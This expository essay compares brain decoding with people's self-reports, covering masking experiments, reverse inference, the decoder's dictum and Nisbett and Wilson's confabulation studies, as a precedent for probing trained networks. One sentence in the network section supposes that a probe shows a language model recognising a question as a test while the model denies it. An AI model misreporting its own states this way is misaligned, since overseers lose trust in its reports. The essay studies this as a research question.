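# Neural decoding and subjective report as a precedent for reading trained networks

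## Decoders and reports as two kinds of evidence about mental content

Neuroscientists have two ways to find out what a person is perceiving or thinking. They can record brain activity and infer the content from it, which is called neural decoding or "brain reading", or they can ask the person. Asking is the much older method, and psychologists have argued about how far to trust the answers since their discipline began in the late nineteenth century. Decoding is also open to doubt. When the two methods disagree, researchers need a reason to believe one over the other. People who study large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, face a similar problem, because they can both read the numbers inside a model and ask it questions.

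Suppose a woman in a brain scanner is shown a photograph of a face for a sixtieth of a second, with a patterned image (a mask) just before it and another just after. She presses a button to report that she had no idea what the photograph showed, but a classifier applied to the activity in her visual cortex outputs "face".

Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, showed 43 people masked images of faces and houses. On trials that people called invisible, activity patterns in object-selective visual cortex still distinguished faces from houses. But people also had to choose "face" or "house" on every trial, guessing if necessary, and on the invisible trials their choices were well above chance. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.20, where zero means pure guessing. For an unbiased guesser, that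 is roughly 73% correct. When the experimenters raised the masks to full contrast, the choices fell to chance (d′ of 0.02). Some category information remained in visual cortex even then, though the evidence for it was weak in the areas that specialise in faces and places.

The result is also a group average. Stein and colleagues measured how closely each person's patterns resembled benchmark patterns from a separate scan, then tested the difference across all 43 people. They drew no conclusions about individual trials, so the example of the woman whose brain activity doesn't match her report is an idealisation of what they found.

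### Recording and decoding brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of nerve cells indirectly, through changes in the blood. When cells in a patch of cortex work harder, more oxygenated blood flows in, the level of deoxygenated haemoglobin drops, and the scanner detects the change. In *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, a legal and ethical analysis, Chandler (2025) cautions that blood flow sometimes rises for reasons other than neuronal activity. The signal also lags behind the neural activity and is spread out over time. Its spatial resolution is coarse, because the scanner divides the brain into boxes called voxels, 1 to 3 millimetres across, and Haynes, in *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*, says each contains up to a million cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It measures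 the cells' activity more directly and can follow it from one fraction of a second to the next, but it locates that activity much less precisely.

A decoder is a statistical model that infers a stimulus, a thought or some other content from recordings like these. Haynes explains the training with an invented example of nine voxels and two pictures, a dog and a cat. Each viewing yields nine numbers, one per voxel, but the first two are enough to show the method. The dog might produce a low value in voxel one and a high value in voxel two (2 and 8, say), and the cat the reverse. With voxel one on the horizontal axis and voxel two on the vertical, repeated viewings of the dog form a cloud at the top left of the plot and those of the cat a cloud at the bottom right, so the pictures can be told apart from either voxel alone. In a harder case, the clouds overlap on each voxel taken singly but lie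 on opposite sides of a diagonal line, so both values are needed. Training the classifier means finding that line, the decision boundary, which need not be straight.

A method flexible enough to find a boundary can also fit one to noise. Researchers therefore set part of the data aside, fit the boundary to the rest, and count how often the held-out readings fall on the correct side. With two equally frequent categories, guessing scores 50%. Another common score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen dog reading as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat reading; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Theoretical chance levels can mislead if something in the procedure leaks information. In *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, Kolisnyk, Rankaduwa and colleagues (2026) recommend checking for this by shuffling the labels so that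 they no longer match the recordings, rerunning the whole procedure, and looking at the resulting score.

A decoder can perform reliably above chance and still be nearly useless for determining what one person saw at one moment. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (Mei and Soto, 2025) re-analysed scans of seven people who had each judged 1,728 briefly flashed pictures as animate or inanimate. Over that many independent trials, a decoder that was right 55% of the time would be about four standard errors above chance, but it would still be wrong on nearly half of the trials.

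What a decoder's output means depends on where its training labels came from. Often the label is the stimulus, such as a face shown on a screen. This label is an independent record of what was on the screen, so both the decoder and the person can be scored against it. No such record exists of what the picture looked like to the person, if it looked like anything. The label can also come from the task, as when the experimenter asks volunteers to imagine a face and labels the next few seconds of brain activity "imagined face". This assumes that the volunteers understood the instruction, tried to follow it and succeeded. Finally, the label can be an earlier report. Chandler gives the example of researchers who note which brain activity accompanies people's statements that they feel anxious, and then look for the same activity in others.

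A decoder trained on stimulus labels estimates what someone was shown, and it can do this better than she can without being right about her experience. A decoder trained on report labels provides evidence about experience, but it can reproduce any mistakes the reports share, so it is poorly suited to checking whether reports are honest or accurate. Many experiments use both kinds of label. Mei and Soto took the category (animate or inanimate) from the picture, then sorted the trials by the viewers' ratings of their own awareness. That let them train a decoder on trials in which one person reported seeing the picture and test it on trials in which another person reported not seeing it.

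Using labels also assumes that the category makes sense and that laboratory examples resemble those outside the laboratory. Chandler asks whether someone who lies because an experimenter told her to has the same motive as a suspect under interrogation. If not, a decoder may perform well on held-out laboratory lies and fail on lies told under interrogation.

### Reports and how they fail

A report is anything a subject says or signals about its own states, including by pressing a button, whether or not it is accurate. Some reports come from introspection, which means forming a judgement about one's own current state through access to that state. Others do not. A man who says he must be angry because he has just slammed a door has made a report without introspecting, since any bystander could have drawn the same inference.

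Psychology's first attempt to build a science on introspection had collapsed by about 1925, according to Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2017) in *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?* The early laboratories could not agree on basic matters such as whether people have thoughts without images, and behaviourists then kept introspection out of mainstream psychology until around 1970. Even a good report, given by a word or a button press, conveys only a small part of what a person sees, and Haynes points out that no technique yet exists for capturing the full detail at every point of the visual field.

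One of the three ways a report can fail is that the person has no access to the state. In Chandler's example, a drowsy person may not notice that she is drowsy, even though drowsiness greatly affects her ability to drive.

Sometimes the person has access and misdescribes what she finds. Hurlburt and colleagues contrast one psychologist's claim that human beings talk to themselves at every waking moment with their own findings from a method in which a beeper goes off at random and an interviewer then asks what was in the person's mind at that instant. Their samples suggest that many people talk to themselves never or almost never. One participant, Susan, heard the beep in an fMRI scanner while she was inwardly saying something like "they *do* look like monkeys" about her boyfriend and his mother. Under questioning she discovered, to her own surprise, that the words had not been clearly formed.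 Without the questioning she would presumably have reported an inner sentence. (The beeper method is itself a kind of report, and Hurlburt and colleagues concede that science has no agreed way to establish its fidelity.)

The remaining failure is insincerity, where the person knows their state but reports something else, perhaps for fear of stigma or the law. All three failures can produce the same false sentence, but they need different remedies. Rewarding honesty may stop a person from lying, but it won't help them report a state they cannot detect. Better questions help with misdescription. A further complication is confabulation, a sincere, fluent but false account of one's own states or reasons, which a person may give without having access to them.

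The masking experiment shows how hard it can be to tell unconscious perception from misdescription. When viewers press "invisible" and then guess well, some researchers conclude that information in the brain guided the guess without the person having access to it as an experience. Others think the viewers saw something faint and were cautious about calling it visible, even though the instructions told them to press "visible" if they had any idea, however vague. Stein and colleagues could not rule out the second reading, because they included no trials without a picture and so could not measure how readily each person pressed "visible".

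### Four ways the evidence can fall

Comparing a decoder's output with a subject's report has four possible outcomes, the simplest of which is agreement. Agreement is more reassuring the more independent the two are, and a decoder trained on reports as labels is not very independent of them.

A decoder can give a positive result when there is no report, because the person cannot speak or nobody asked. Kolisnyk and colleagues describe a patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state (awake at times, but with no behavioural sign of awareness) in whom researchers found face-specific activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region of visual cortex. The patient recovered, and later reports suggest that the activity occurred without any experience of seeing faces. Such later reports are the closest available substitute for the missing one, but they rely on memory, and a patient might have had an experience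 and forgotten it.

In the reverse case, a person reports a content but the classifier stays at chance. Haynes found no sensory information in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, even for pictures that viewers saw clearly. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the viewers. Either that region does not carry the content or fMRI is too coarse to detect it. The second explanation is plausible, since Mei and Soto did find such information in frontal and parietal regions. A null result is more convincing when the same method has succeeded elsewhere. In the EEG experiments of *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, a decoder could tell whether two objects were related only when people saw them consciously, which makes it harder to blame the failure on EEG. Even so, the method of hiding the picture matters. Fogelson, Kohler and colleagues (2014), in *Unconscious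 neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible*, hid faces and tools in two ways and found that the brain encoded the category of the unseen picture very differently in each.

The remaining possibility is contradiction, where the report rules out what the decoder indicates. How many cases count as contradictions depends on how one words the decoder's output. Haynes and Rees (2005) used activity in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, to predict which of two tilted line patterns a masked display contained, although the viewers could not tell the patterns apart. If the output means "the activity in this region differs with the tilt of the lines", it is compatible with a viewer's report that she cannot see the tilt, but if it means "she is seeing lines that tilt left", it contradicts her. The experiment supports the first wording. The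 second needs a further argument, and it is disputed whether decodable information counts as information that the brain represents. People also get some benefit of the doubt about their own minds, which philosophers call first-person authority.

### Reverse inference

Experiments usually run from mind to brain. A researcher puts people in some mental state and observes the activity that follows. Reverse inference goes the other way, from observed activity to the mental state that probably accompanies it, and every decoder that makes a claim about someone's mind relies on it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined the habit of concluding that a mental process is under way because a certain brain region is active. He found the inference deductively invalid, though capable of adding some evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength, as *Data Triangulation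 in Consumer Neuroscience* sets out:

P(state | activity) = P(activity | state) × P(state) / P(activity)

The left side is the probability of the state given the activity, which is what one wants to know. The first term on the right is how often the activity appears when the state is present, which is what the laboratory measures. P(state) is the base rate, or how common the state is before anyone looks at the brain. P(activity) is how often the activity appears for any reason, including when the state is absent. The false-call rate is the share of cases without the state in which the activity still appears.

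How often a decoder's positive result is right depends on how common the mental state is, as well as on the decoder's error rates. Suppose a decoder gives a positive result for 80% of the moments when a person is seeing a face and 10% of the moments when she is not. In an experiment where she sees a face in 500 of 1,000 moments, the decoder gives 400 correct positives and 50 false ones, so a positive is right 89% of the time. In a setting where she sees a face in only 50 of 1,000 moments, the same decoder gives 40 correct positives and 95 false ones, so a positive is right about 30% of the time. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise that 30% to about 81%.

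So an accuracy figure from the laboratory can't be applied to other settings by itself. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the base rate always depends on the task, though the equation leaves this out for brevity. The selectivity of the activity matters just as much. In a later paper, Poldrack explains that activation in a region engaged by many mental processes adds little evidence for any one of them, while activation in a very selective region adds a great deal. His test case was Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, where researchers had often taken activation as a sign of language processing.

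Forced-choice decoding can also mislead. A classifier trained only to distinguish faces from houses will output one of the two even when the person is looking at a shoe or has her eyes shut. Kolisnyk and colleagues therefore call for null blocks, periods of recording with nothing to decode, in which a reliable decoder should return no content. They add that current systems cannot reconstruct the absence of experience, which may be the correct answer for some patients.

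### The same two kinds of evidence in a trained network

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list, or vector, that the network computes at a given layer and position for a particular input. For example, Mei and Soto adapted ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and fed it the pictures that their volunteers had viewed. For each picture they read out a vector of 300 numbers from a layer near the end and compared the vectors with the brain scans. The vectors for animate and inanimate pictures formed separate clusters.

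A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. As with the dog-and-cat decoder, they fit a boundary to labelled examples, test it on held-out data and compare its accuracy with chance. The labels raise the same questions, since they may come from the input, from an instruction or from something the model said. The recordings are far better than those from brains. Haynes notes that no method can establish the state of every neuron in a piece of living tissue, whereas anyone who runs a network can copy every activation exactly, so a probe's mistakes cannot come from imprecise recording.

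Researchers can also intervene on a network by changing an internal state and observing how the output changes. Suppose a probe finds a pattern that accompanies the past tense. If adding that pattern to the activations of a present-tense sentence makes the model continue in the past tense, the pattern affects the model's output, which the probe alone would not have shown. Devices that stimulate the human brain also allow a kind of intervention, but a much less precise one.

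A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, usually after further training that makes it answer as a helpful assistant. When asked whether it is sure of an answer, it will produce a sentence about its confidence, which is a report by the definition above. That report may not come from introspection. Human writing is full of people describing how sure they are, and a model could produce a fitting sentence from that writing alone, with no access to the activations that produced its answer. Lack of access and misdescription are easy to apply to models as ways for a report to fail. Insincerity is harder to apply, because it requires that the model in some sense holds the information that its statement denies.

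A probe may indicate that a model has recognised a question as a test while the model writes that it has not. Neuroscientists and psychologists have studied similar conflicts for decades, in viewers of masked pictures, people explaining their own choices, patients who cannot move and sleepers woken from dreams. They have settled some of them, usually by finding ground truth that neither the decoder nor the speaker could influence. Which of their methods still work on a trained network, which learned to talk about itself from human text and whose internal values can all be inspected and changed?

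## Brain-reading experiments on what people see, imagine and intend

A decoder is easiest to check when the experimenter chooses what the person looks at, because both the decoder's output and the person's report can be compared with the picture on the screen. Checking is harder for imagined scenes and intentions, because the experimenter knows only what the person agreed to imagine or what they did a few seconds later.

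### Gratings and photographs

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, scanned four people while they looked at gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) tilted at one of eight angles. A decoder could use activity in the early visual areas at the back of the brain to identify which angle the person was seeing, and most of its errors fell on neighbouring angles.

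This was unexpected because cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to particular tilts, but a single voxel contains tens of thousands of cells that respond to different tilts, so it should respond about equally to all of them. De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) explain in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that some voxels had a slight bias towards one tilt or another. A single voxel's bias was not necessarily informative, but a classifier that combined many of these biases across V1 could identify the grating.

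Kamitani and Tong then laid two gratings over each other, one at 45 degrees and one at 135, and asked people to attend to one of them. The image was the same whichever grating the person attended to, so a decoder that responded only to the image would have been right about 50% of the time. Their decoder, trained on single gratings, matched the attended grating roughly 80% of the time. The ground truth is weaker than in the first experiment, because the researchers had to assume that people attended to the grating they were told to.

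Both results came from forced-choice classifiers, which, as *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) points out, cannot go beyond their training categories. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, avoided this limit by predicting brain activity from images rather than the reverse. For each voxel, they built a model that uses the visual features of any photograph to predict the voxel's response to it. Given a new scan, they predicted the activity for every photograph on a list and chose the one whose prediction correlated best with the measured activity.

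The researchers scanned two participants in 70 runs over five days, according to Gallant Lab's *Natural Images fMRI Data (vim-1)*. From a list of 120 new photographs, the method identified the right one 110 times out of 120 (92%) for one participant and 86 times (72%) for the other. Guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The method also worked with a list of 1,000 photographs. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged brain activity over repeated viewings of each photograph. The right photograph was always on the list, so the task was a forced choice.

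### Videos, watched and recalled

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated sentences from brain activity instead of choosing from a list. Over about 17 hours of experiments each, six native Japanese speakers watched 2,180 short silent videos and later recalled 72 of them with their eyes closed. Online workers had written 20 English captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict those numbers from brain activity.

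The program turns the numbers back into words by searching for a sentence that matches them. It starts from a meaningless placeholder, and a second language model suggests changes by blanking out words, or inserting blanks, and filling them in. The program converts each candidate sentence into numbers, keeps the candidates closest to the numbers decoded from the brain, and repeats the cycle 100 times. The text is fragmentary at first but eventually resembles a caption.

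Horikawa then compared the sentence generated for each watched video with the captions of 100 videos. The correct video ranked first about half the time for all six people, compared with 1% for guessing. For recalled videos, the most proficient participants reached nearly 40%. These figures come from averages over five viewings or five recollections, although a single recollection sometimes produced comprehensible text.

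A language model can write a plausible sentence from very little, so Horikawa checked how much of each sentence came from brain activity. Shuffling the words of a finished description made it match the decoded numbers less well. When he trained a decoder on captions with scrambled word order, the output became incoherent, though it still contained appropriate words. Both checks suggest that the decoded activity contributed to the structure of the sentences. But almost all the videos showed ordinary scenes, and Horikawa acknowledges that it is unclear how well the method would work on an unusual one, such as a man biting a dog. If the output described that scene as a dog biting a man, the viewer's own account would be a better guide to what they saw.

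For this reason Horikawa describes the method as an "interpretive interface" and warns against treating the text as a literal reconstruction of what was in the person's mind. The text also depends on the language models, the videos and the instructions given to the caption writers. These writers, for instance, described only what was visible, so the generated descriptions seldom mention the viewer's impressions or emotions. Horikawa thinks that training on the viewers' own reports might bring the output closer to their experience.

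The recall experiment is also harder to interpret because, before each recollection, people read a description of the video that Horikawa had taken from the same 20 captions. The fMRI signal lags, so some of the activity he decoded during recall could have come from the reading. He responds that decoding was worse during the reading period for everyone and close to chance for most, and that he trained the decoder only on silent videos. He still wants tests on spontaneous imagery, where no prompt fixes the content in advance.

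Other groups also work in two stages. Kamitani Lab describes a "translator" that maps brain activity to a neural network's internal numerical representation and a "generator" that makes images or sounds from the result. In 2023 researchers there used this approach to reconstruct visual illusions. Illusions are a useful test because what a person sees differs from what is on the screen, so a decoder that reproduces the illusion matches the person's perception rather than the stimulus.

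### Pictures that people say they did not see

In the best-known conflict between decoder and report, Haynes and Rees decoded the tilt of masked gratings when subjects could not report it. They did this by pooling slight biases across V1, much as Kamitani and Tong did in the same year. The obvious conclusion is that visual cortex still processes a stimulus that never reaches awareness.

Barnett, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, found a different pattern. They mainly wanted to know whether the brain registers vividness in the same way for different stimuli, but as a check they also tried to decode the stimuli, separately for trials that people rated as clearer and less clear. One of the two existing data sets they used came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that neural activity produces,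 millisecond by millisecond. In that experiment, 17 people saw a square or a diamond for a thirtieth of a second, followed by visual noise, and rated their awareness on a four-step scale from "no experience" to "clear experience". Barnett and colleagues could decode the shape only when people gave one of the two higher ratings.

The other data set came from an fMRI experiment in which 29 people saw a picture of a rooster, a fish, a watering can or a football for about a sixtieth of a second before a mask appeared. A decoder applied to visual cortex correctly classified the pictures as animate or inanimate on 52% of high-visibility trials, which was reliably above chance, and on 49.6% of low-visibility trials, which was not reliably above chance.

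These results are only tentative evidence that content disappears from the recording when it disappears from experience. In the fMRI data, each person contributed about 125 high-visibility trials but only about 54 low-visibility ones. If every trial is treated as independent, which is a simplification, 52% accuracy over all the high-visibility trials is about 2.4 standard errors above chance. The same accuracy over the low-visibility trials would be only about 1.6 standard errors above chance, and the experiment would have failed to detect an effect of that size roughly half the time. Low-visibility trials were also defined as those below the person's own median rating, so some of these pictures may have been partly visible.

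The MEG data do not have this problem, since there were slightly more low-rated than high-rated trials. But the original experimenters adjusted the contrast of the shapes throughout the session to get enough trials with each rating, so the shapes that people rated as clear were probably also physically stronger. A decoder might do better on them for that reason alone. In the fMRI experiment, where the timing of picture and mask was the same on every trial that Barnett and colleagues analysed, the difference between the two accuracies is small and uncertain.

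The two studies therefore don't contradict each other outright. Haynes and Rees decoded tilt, which V1 is known to process, while Barnett and colleagues decoded shapes and categories under other masks. Fogelson and colleagues had already found that the method of hiding a picture changes what the brain encodes about it. Stein and colleagues, like Mei and Soto, did find category information on trials that people called invisible. The evidence suggests decodable content gets weaker as visibility falls. Whether it ever reaches zero depends on the stimulus, the mask and the number of trials, and a null result from a few dozen trials per person is weak evidence that it does.

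### Choices predicted before people report making them

Intentions are even harder to decode, because they don't correspond to anything shown on a screen. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) asked people in a scanner to press a left or a right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters appeared at a rate of two per second, and after each press the person indicated which letter had been showing when they decided. A decoder applied to patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in part of the parietal cortex predicted which button the person would press about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictive activity began about seven seconds before the reported moment of decision, or perhaps ten seconds allowing for the lag in the fMRI signal.

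An accuracy of 60% is weak evidence for the conclusion many readers drew, that the brain decides and the person finds out later. If the choice had already been made, a good decoder could in principle predict it almost every time. Noisy recordings could explain the shortfall, but so could early activity that only inclines the person one way, since someone slightly inclined to press left may still press right. In that case the early activity influences the decision, and the reported moment of deciding could be quite accurate.

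The order of a person's choices offers another explanation. People who try to choose spontaneously tend to produce regular sequences, for example by switching sides too often. Brain activity left over from the last choice could then predict the next one without reflecting an intention. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How predictable are "spontaneous decisions" and "hidden intentions"?*, gave a classifier only their volunteers' preceding choices, and it predicted the next choice about as well as the scans had in the earlier experiment.

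People reported when they decided by judging which letter was showing at that moment. This is an odd task, and they could easily be wrong by half a second or more, but they are unlikely to be wrong by seven seconds. A decision of this sort may build up gradually, though, with no exact moment to report, so that people choose some point when the experimenter asks for one.

The decoder predicted a button press, which anyone could observe. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* mentions a distinction others have drawn between "brain reading", which predicts overt behaviour, and "mind reading", which predicts subjective states. By that standard, the experiment by Soon and colleagues is brain reading. Its information about the subjective state, the moment when the person felt the decision, comes entirely from that person's report.

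### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum holds that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. On this view, if a decoder can extract the tilt of a hidden grating from V1, that is strong evidence that V1 represents the tilt. The paper cites prominent neuroscientists who rely on the dictum. It defines a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A wall thermometer carries information about a house's temperature, but if it isn't connected to the heating, the heating doesn't use it.

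The dictum does have a rationale. Most researchers use linear classifiers, which multiply the value of each voxel by a weight and add up the results. A single neuron that receives signals from many others could do roughly the same. Researchers therefore reason that if a linear classifier can extract the tilt, the next stage of the brain could too. They tend to distrust more flexible classifiers because those can extract information that no neuron could use.

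Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy as well, because they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is orientation in V1. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells there handle tilt, but they still disagree about what an fMRI classifier picks up. It could be uneven sampling of the tiny columns in which cells with similar preferences cluster. It could instead be a bias in the large-scale map of the visual field, such as a preference for lines that radiate from the centre of gaze, or a response to the edges of the grating. Only the column explanation involves the code that the brain is thought to use for tilt.

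Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, later found neighbouring 2-millimetre voxels with opposite orientation preferences in a small patch of V1, and each set of voxels was enough to decode orientation. The large-scale account, which relies on a smooth map across the whole area, cannot fully explain this, so finer structure must contribute. The finding makes the orientation results more credible, but it does not show that the classifier combines the voxels in anything like the way the brain combines its cells.

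The mismatch between decoding accuracy and how cells respond is clearer for motion. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 do. Yet fMRI decoders do better in V1, with 86% accuracy against 65% in one comparison that Ritchie and colleagues cite. Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy would therefore put V5/MT+ below V1, even though V5/MT+ is more specialised for motion.

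Failed decoding is no more reliable as evidence of what the brain represents. In macaque monkeys, recordings from single cells show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent the identity of a face. When researchers scanned the same system with fMRI, they could decode which way a face was turned but not whose face it was. The same caution applies to the null results of Barnett and colleagues, since cells can carry information that a scan does not pick up.

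A defender of the dictum might ask for a link to behaviour. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people who were judging shapes and tried to decode the shape category from their brain activity. In the lateral occipital cortex, an area that responds to objects, decoding worked only when people answered correctly. In early visual areas, it worked whether or not they were right. So the early areas contained information about the shape that apparently didn't help people answer.

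Ritchie and colleagues accept that such a link helps but don't think it is enough, because brain activity can vary with the information that guides a response without itself guiding the response. They want researchers to test whether the structure of the activity predicts the structure of the behaviour, through a psychological model of how people make the judgement. In one approach, people rate how similar many pictures are to each other, and researchers check whether pictures rated as similar also evoke similar activity. In another, researchers measure how far each activity pattern lies from the classifier's decision boundary. Models of human judgement imply that people respond faster to clear cases than to borderline ones, and Carlson and Ritchie found in two studies that people did respond faster when the pattern was further from the boundary. Ritchie and colleagues say such results show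 how to proceed but do not suffice to establish what is represented.

### Prediction without explanation

Weiskopf distinguishes finding out what a person is thinking from explaining cognition. Someone who wants only the first may not care whether the decoder uses the same information as the brain. In a predictive reverse inference, researchers conclude that certain brain activity makes a mental process probable. In a functional reverse inference, they also conclude that the activity indicates the process because the brain area's function is to produce it.

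He compares predictive indicators to biomarkers in medicine. Doctors can track diabetes through a form of haemoglobin in the blood, and a biomarker may be only a by-product of the disease. In the brain, one area might carry out a process and also cause activity in a neighbouring area, which would then predict the process equally well without performing it. On his account, a neural signature of deception could be accurate enough to matter in court without explaining how the brain forms an intention to deceive.

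This difference matters if something, perhaps a drug or an injury, breaks the connection between the two areas. The by-product then stops predicting the process, and a researcher who knows only the correlation would not expect the change. Similarly, the 60% accurate predictions of button presses show that some early activity correlates with later choices, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether that activity causes the choice or merely follows from the previous choice.

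Weiskopf thinks pattern analysis makes this mistake easier because its methods are very sensitive, draw on activity from all over the brain, give unstable results and don't show what causes what. He also worries that the field's aims are changing. Some neuroscientists now argue that accurate prediction deserves at least as much weight as explanation, and he cites studies in which brain activity in a few smokers predicted how well an anti-smoking campaign would work on the population. He doesn't see the two aims as opposed and wants researchers to pursue both.

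### The defence of decoding

Accuracy on held-out trials from a single experiment proves little. The best evidence for decoding is a decoder that works in a condition absent from its training. A classifier can exploit an accidental difference between two sets of pictures, but that difference is unlikely to help once the person is no longer looking at them. Kamitani and Tong's decoder was trained on single gratings and still worked when only the person's attention changed. Horikawa's was trained on brain activity from people watching videos and still worked when they recalled videos with their eyes closed. He also found that features based on meaning carried over from watching to recalling better than purely visual ones, as one would expect if seeing and remembering share a representation of what happened in the scene.

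Such success is hard to explain unless the activity during recall resembles the activity during viewing in a way that depends on the content. It doesn't show that the person uses that activity to recall the video, so part of the objection by Ritchie and colleagues stands. But that part may not matter much to someone who wants to know which video a person is recalling.

Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, try to define what counts as mind reading. Two of their conditions concern the test phase. The person must not deliberately produce words or other agreed symbols, and the predicting algorithm must receive only neural data. A result that also relied on how long a person took to press a button wouldn't qualify. They also exclude paralysed patients who answer "yes" by counting backwards to raise activity in a language area, because these patients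 are sending a message in code. Horikawa's recall experiment appears to meet both conditions. People read a prompt before they began, but they produced no words, and the decoder received only their scans.

The same authors allow reports in the training phase and let experimenters use behaviour to check that a volunteer understood the task. They judge a method's proficiency by how fine its decoded distinctions are, how well it generalises, and how little it depends on a stimulus or on background knowledge. Mind captioning decodes fine detail but depends heavily on background knowledge, which the language models and the captions supply.

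Another safeguard is to make the background knowledge explicit. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, accept that most decoders achieve their accuracy by working only in one narrow setting. They fitted a Bayesian model to more than 11,000 published fMRI studies, linking locations in the brain with the words researchers used to describe their results. A user can give the model prior information about the context, which changes the interpretation. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, for example, may mean one thing when a person is listening to speech and another when she is holding back a response. Inferences from such databases cover almost any frequently studied mental process, but they are less precise. Rubin and colleagues describe those in earlier work as coarse and highly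 uncertain, and only about half of the 200 topics their own model found were clearly interpretable.

### When the decoder is positive and the report is negative

Together, the decoder and the reports in Haynes and Rees's experiment show that the recorded activity contained information about the tilt. They do not show whether the rest of the brain used that information, or whether the viewer experienced the tilt or could act on it.

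Behaviour can sometimes show whether the brain uses the information that a decoder finds. If someone looks at stripes tilted to the left for a while, upright stripes afterwards seem to tilt to the right. Haynes and Rees began from earlier evidence that this aftereffect occurs even when people don't consciously see the tilted stripes. Some part of the visual system must therefore respond to tilt that the person cannot report. The information in V1 thus plausibly has effects, although the aftereffect could depend on activity other than the patterns the decoder picked up. Stein and colleagues' viewers guessed above chance, which is similar evidence of use if they really saw nothing.

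People can also deny having a particular form of experience while plainly having the information. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024), volunteers remembered the tilt of a grating and then turned another grating to match it. A decoder reconstructed the remembered tilt from early visual areas at about 12 percentage points above chance, and the signal was present in people with weak mental imagery as well as those with strong imagery. The result doesn't show that weak imagers were wrong about their imagery. Participants turned the second grating close to the right angle, so they knew the tilt, and some may have remembered it without forming much of a picture.

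The masked gratings are different, because the viewers could not tell the two tilts apart even when they had to choose, so whatever information V1 carried about the tilt did not inform their choices. The viewers may still have had a very brief experience of the tilt and lost it before they could answer, and neither the scan nor the button press can rule that out.

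## Experiments on people who misreport the reasons for their choices

In the masking experiments, researchers asked people what they could see. Other researchers ask people why they made a choice, and can check the answer without recording the brain. They arrange for a known cause to influence the choice, ask the person for the reason, and compare the answer with that cause rather than with a decoder's output.

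Experimenters usually introduce a known cause by dividing people into groups at random and treating the groups alike except in one respect. If the groups then behave differently, the difference in treatment is the cause, whatever the people themselves believe. Someone who leaves that difference out of her explanation, or denies that it mattered, seems to have misreported her reasons.

### Causes that people leave out

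Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected experiments of this kind and added several of their own. In the best known, an interviewer in a shop showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for a reason, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

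Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying to influence people's choices with the smell of the clothes. They don't know why it occurs. One guess is that shoppers pass over the first items they see and choose one later in the row.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, then did a word-association task. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had played a part, about a third agreed, but their agreement did not match the real effect. For some words nobody reported an influence,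 and for others far more students reported one than the cue had probably affected.

In an older experiment, from 1931, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said that the twirled weight had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

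People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

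Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. But their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Reasons that an outsider could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a judgement by considering what would plausibly cause it, using beliefs they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they reached it. On this account a report can be correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one, but an outsider could have given the same answer.

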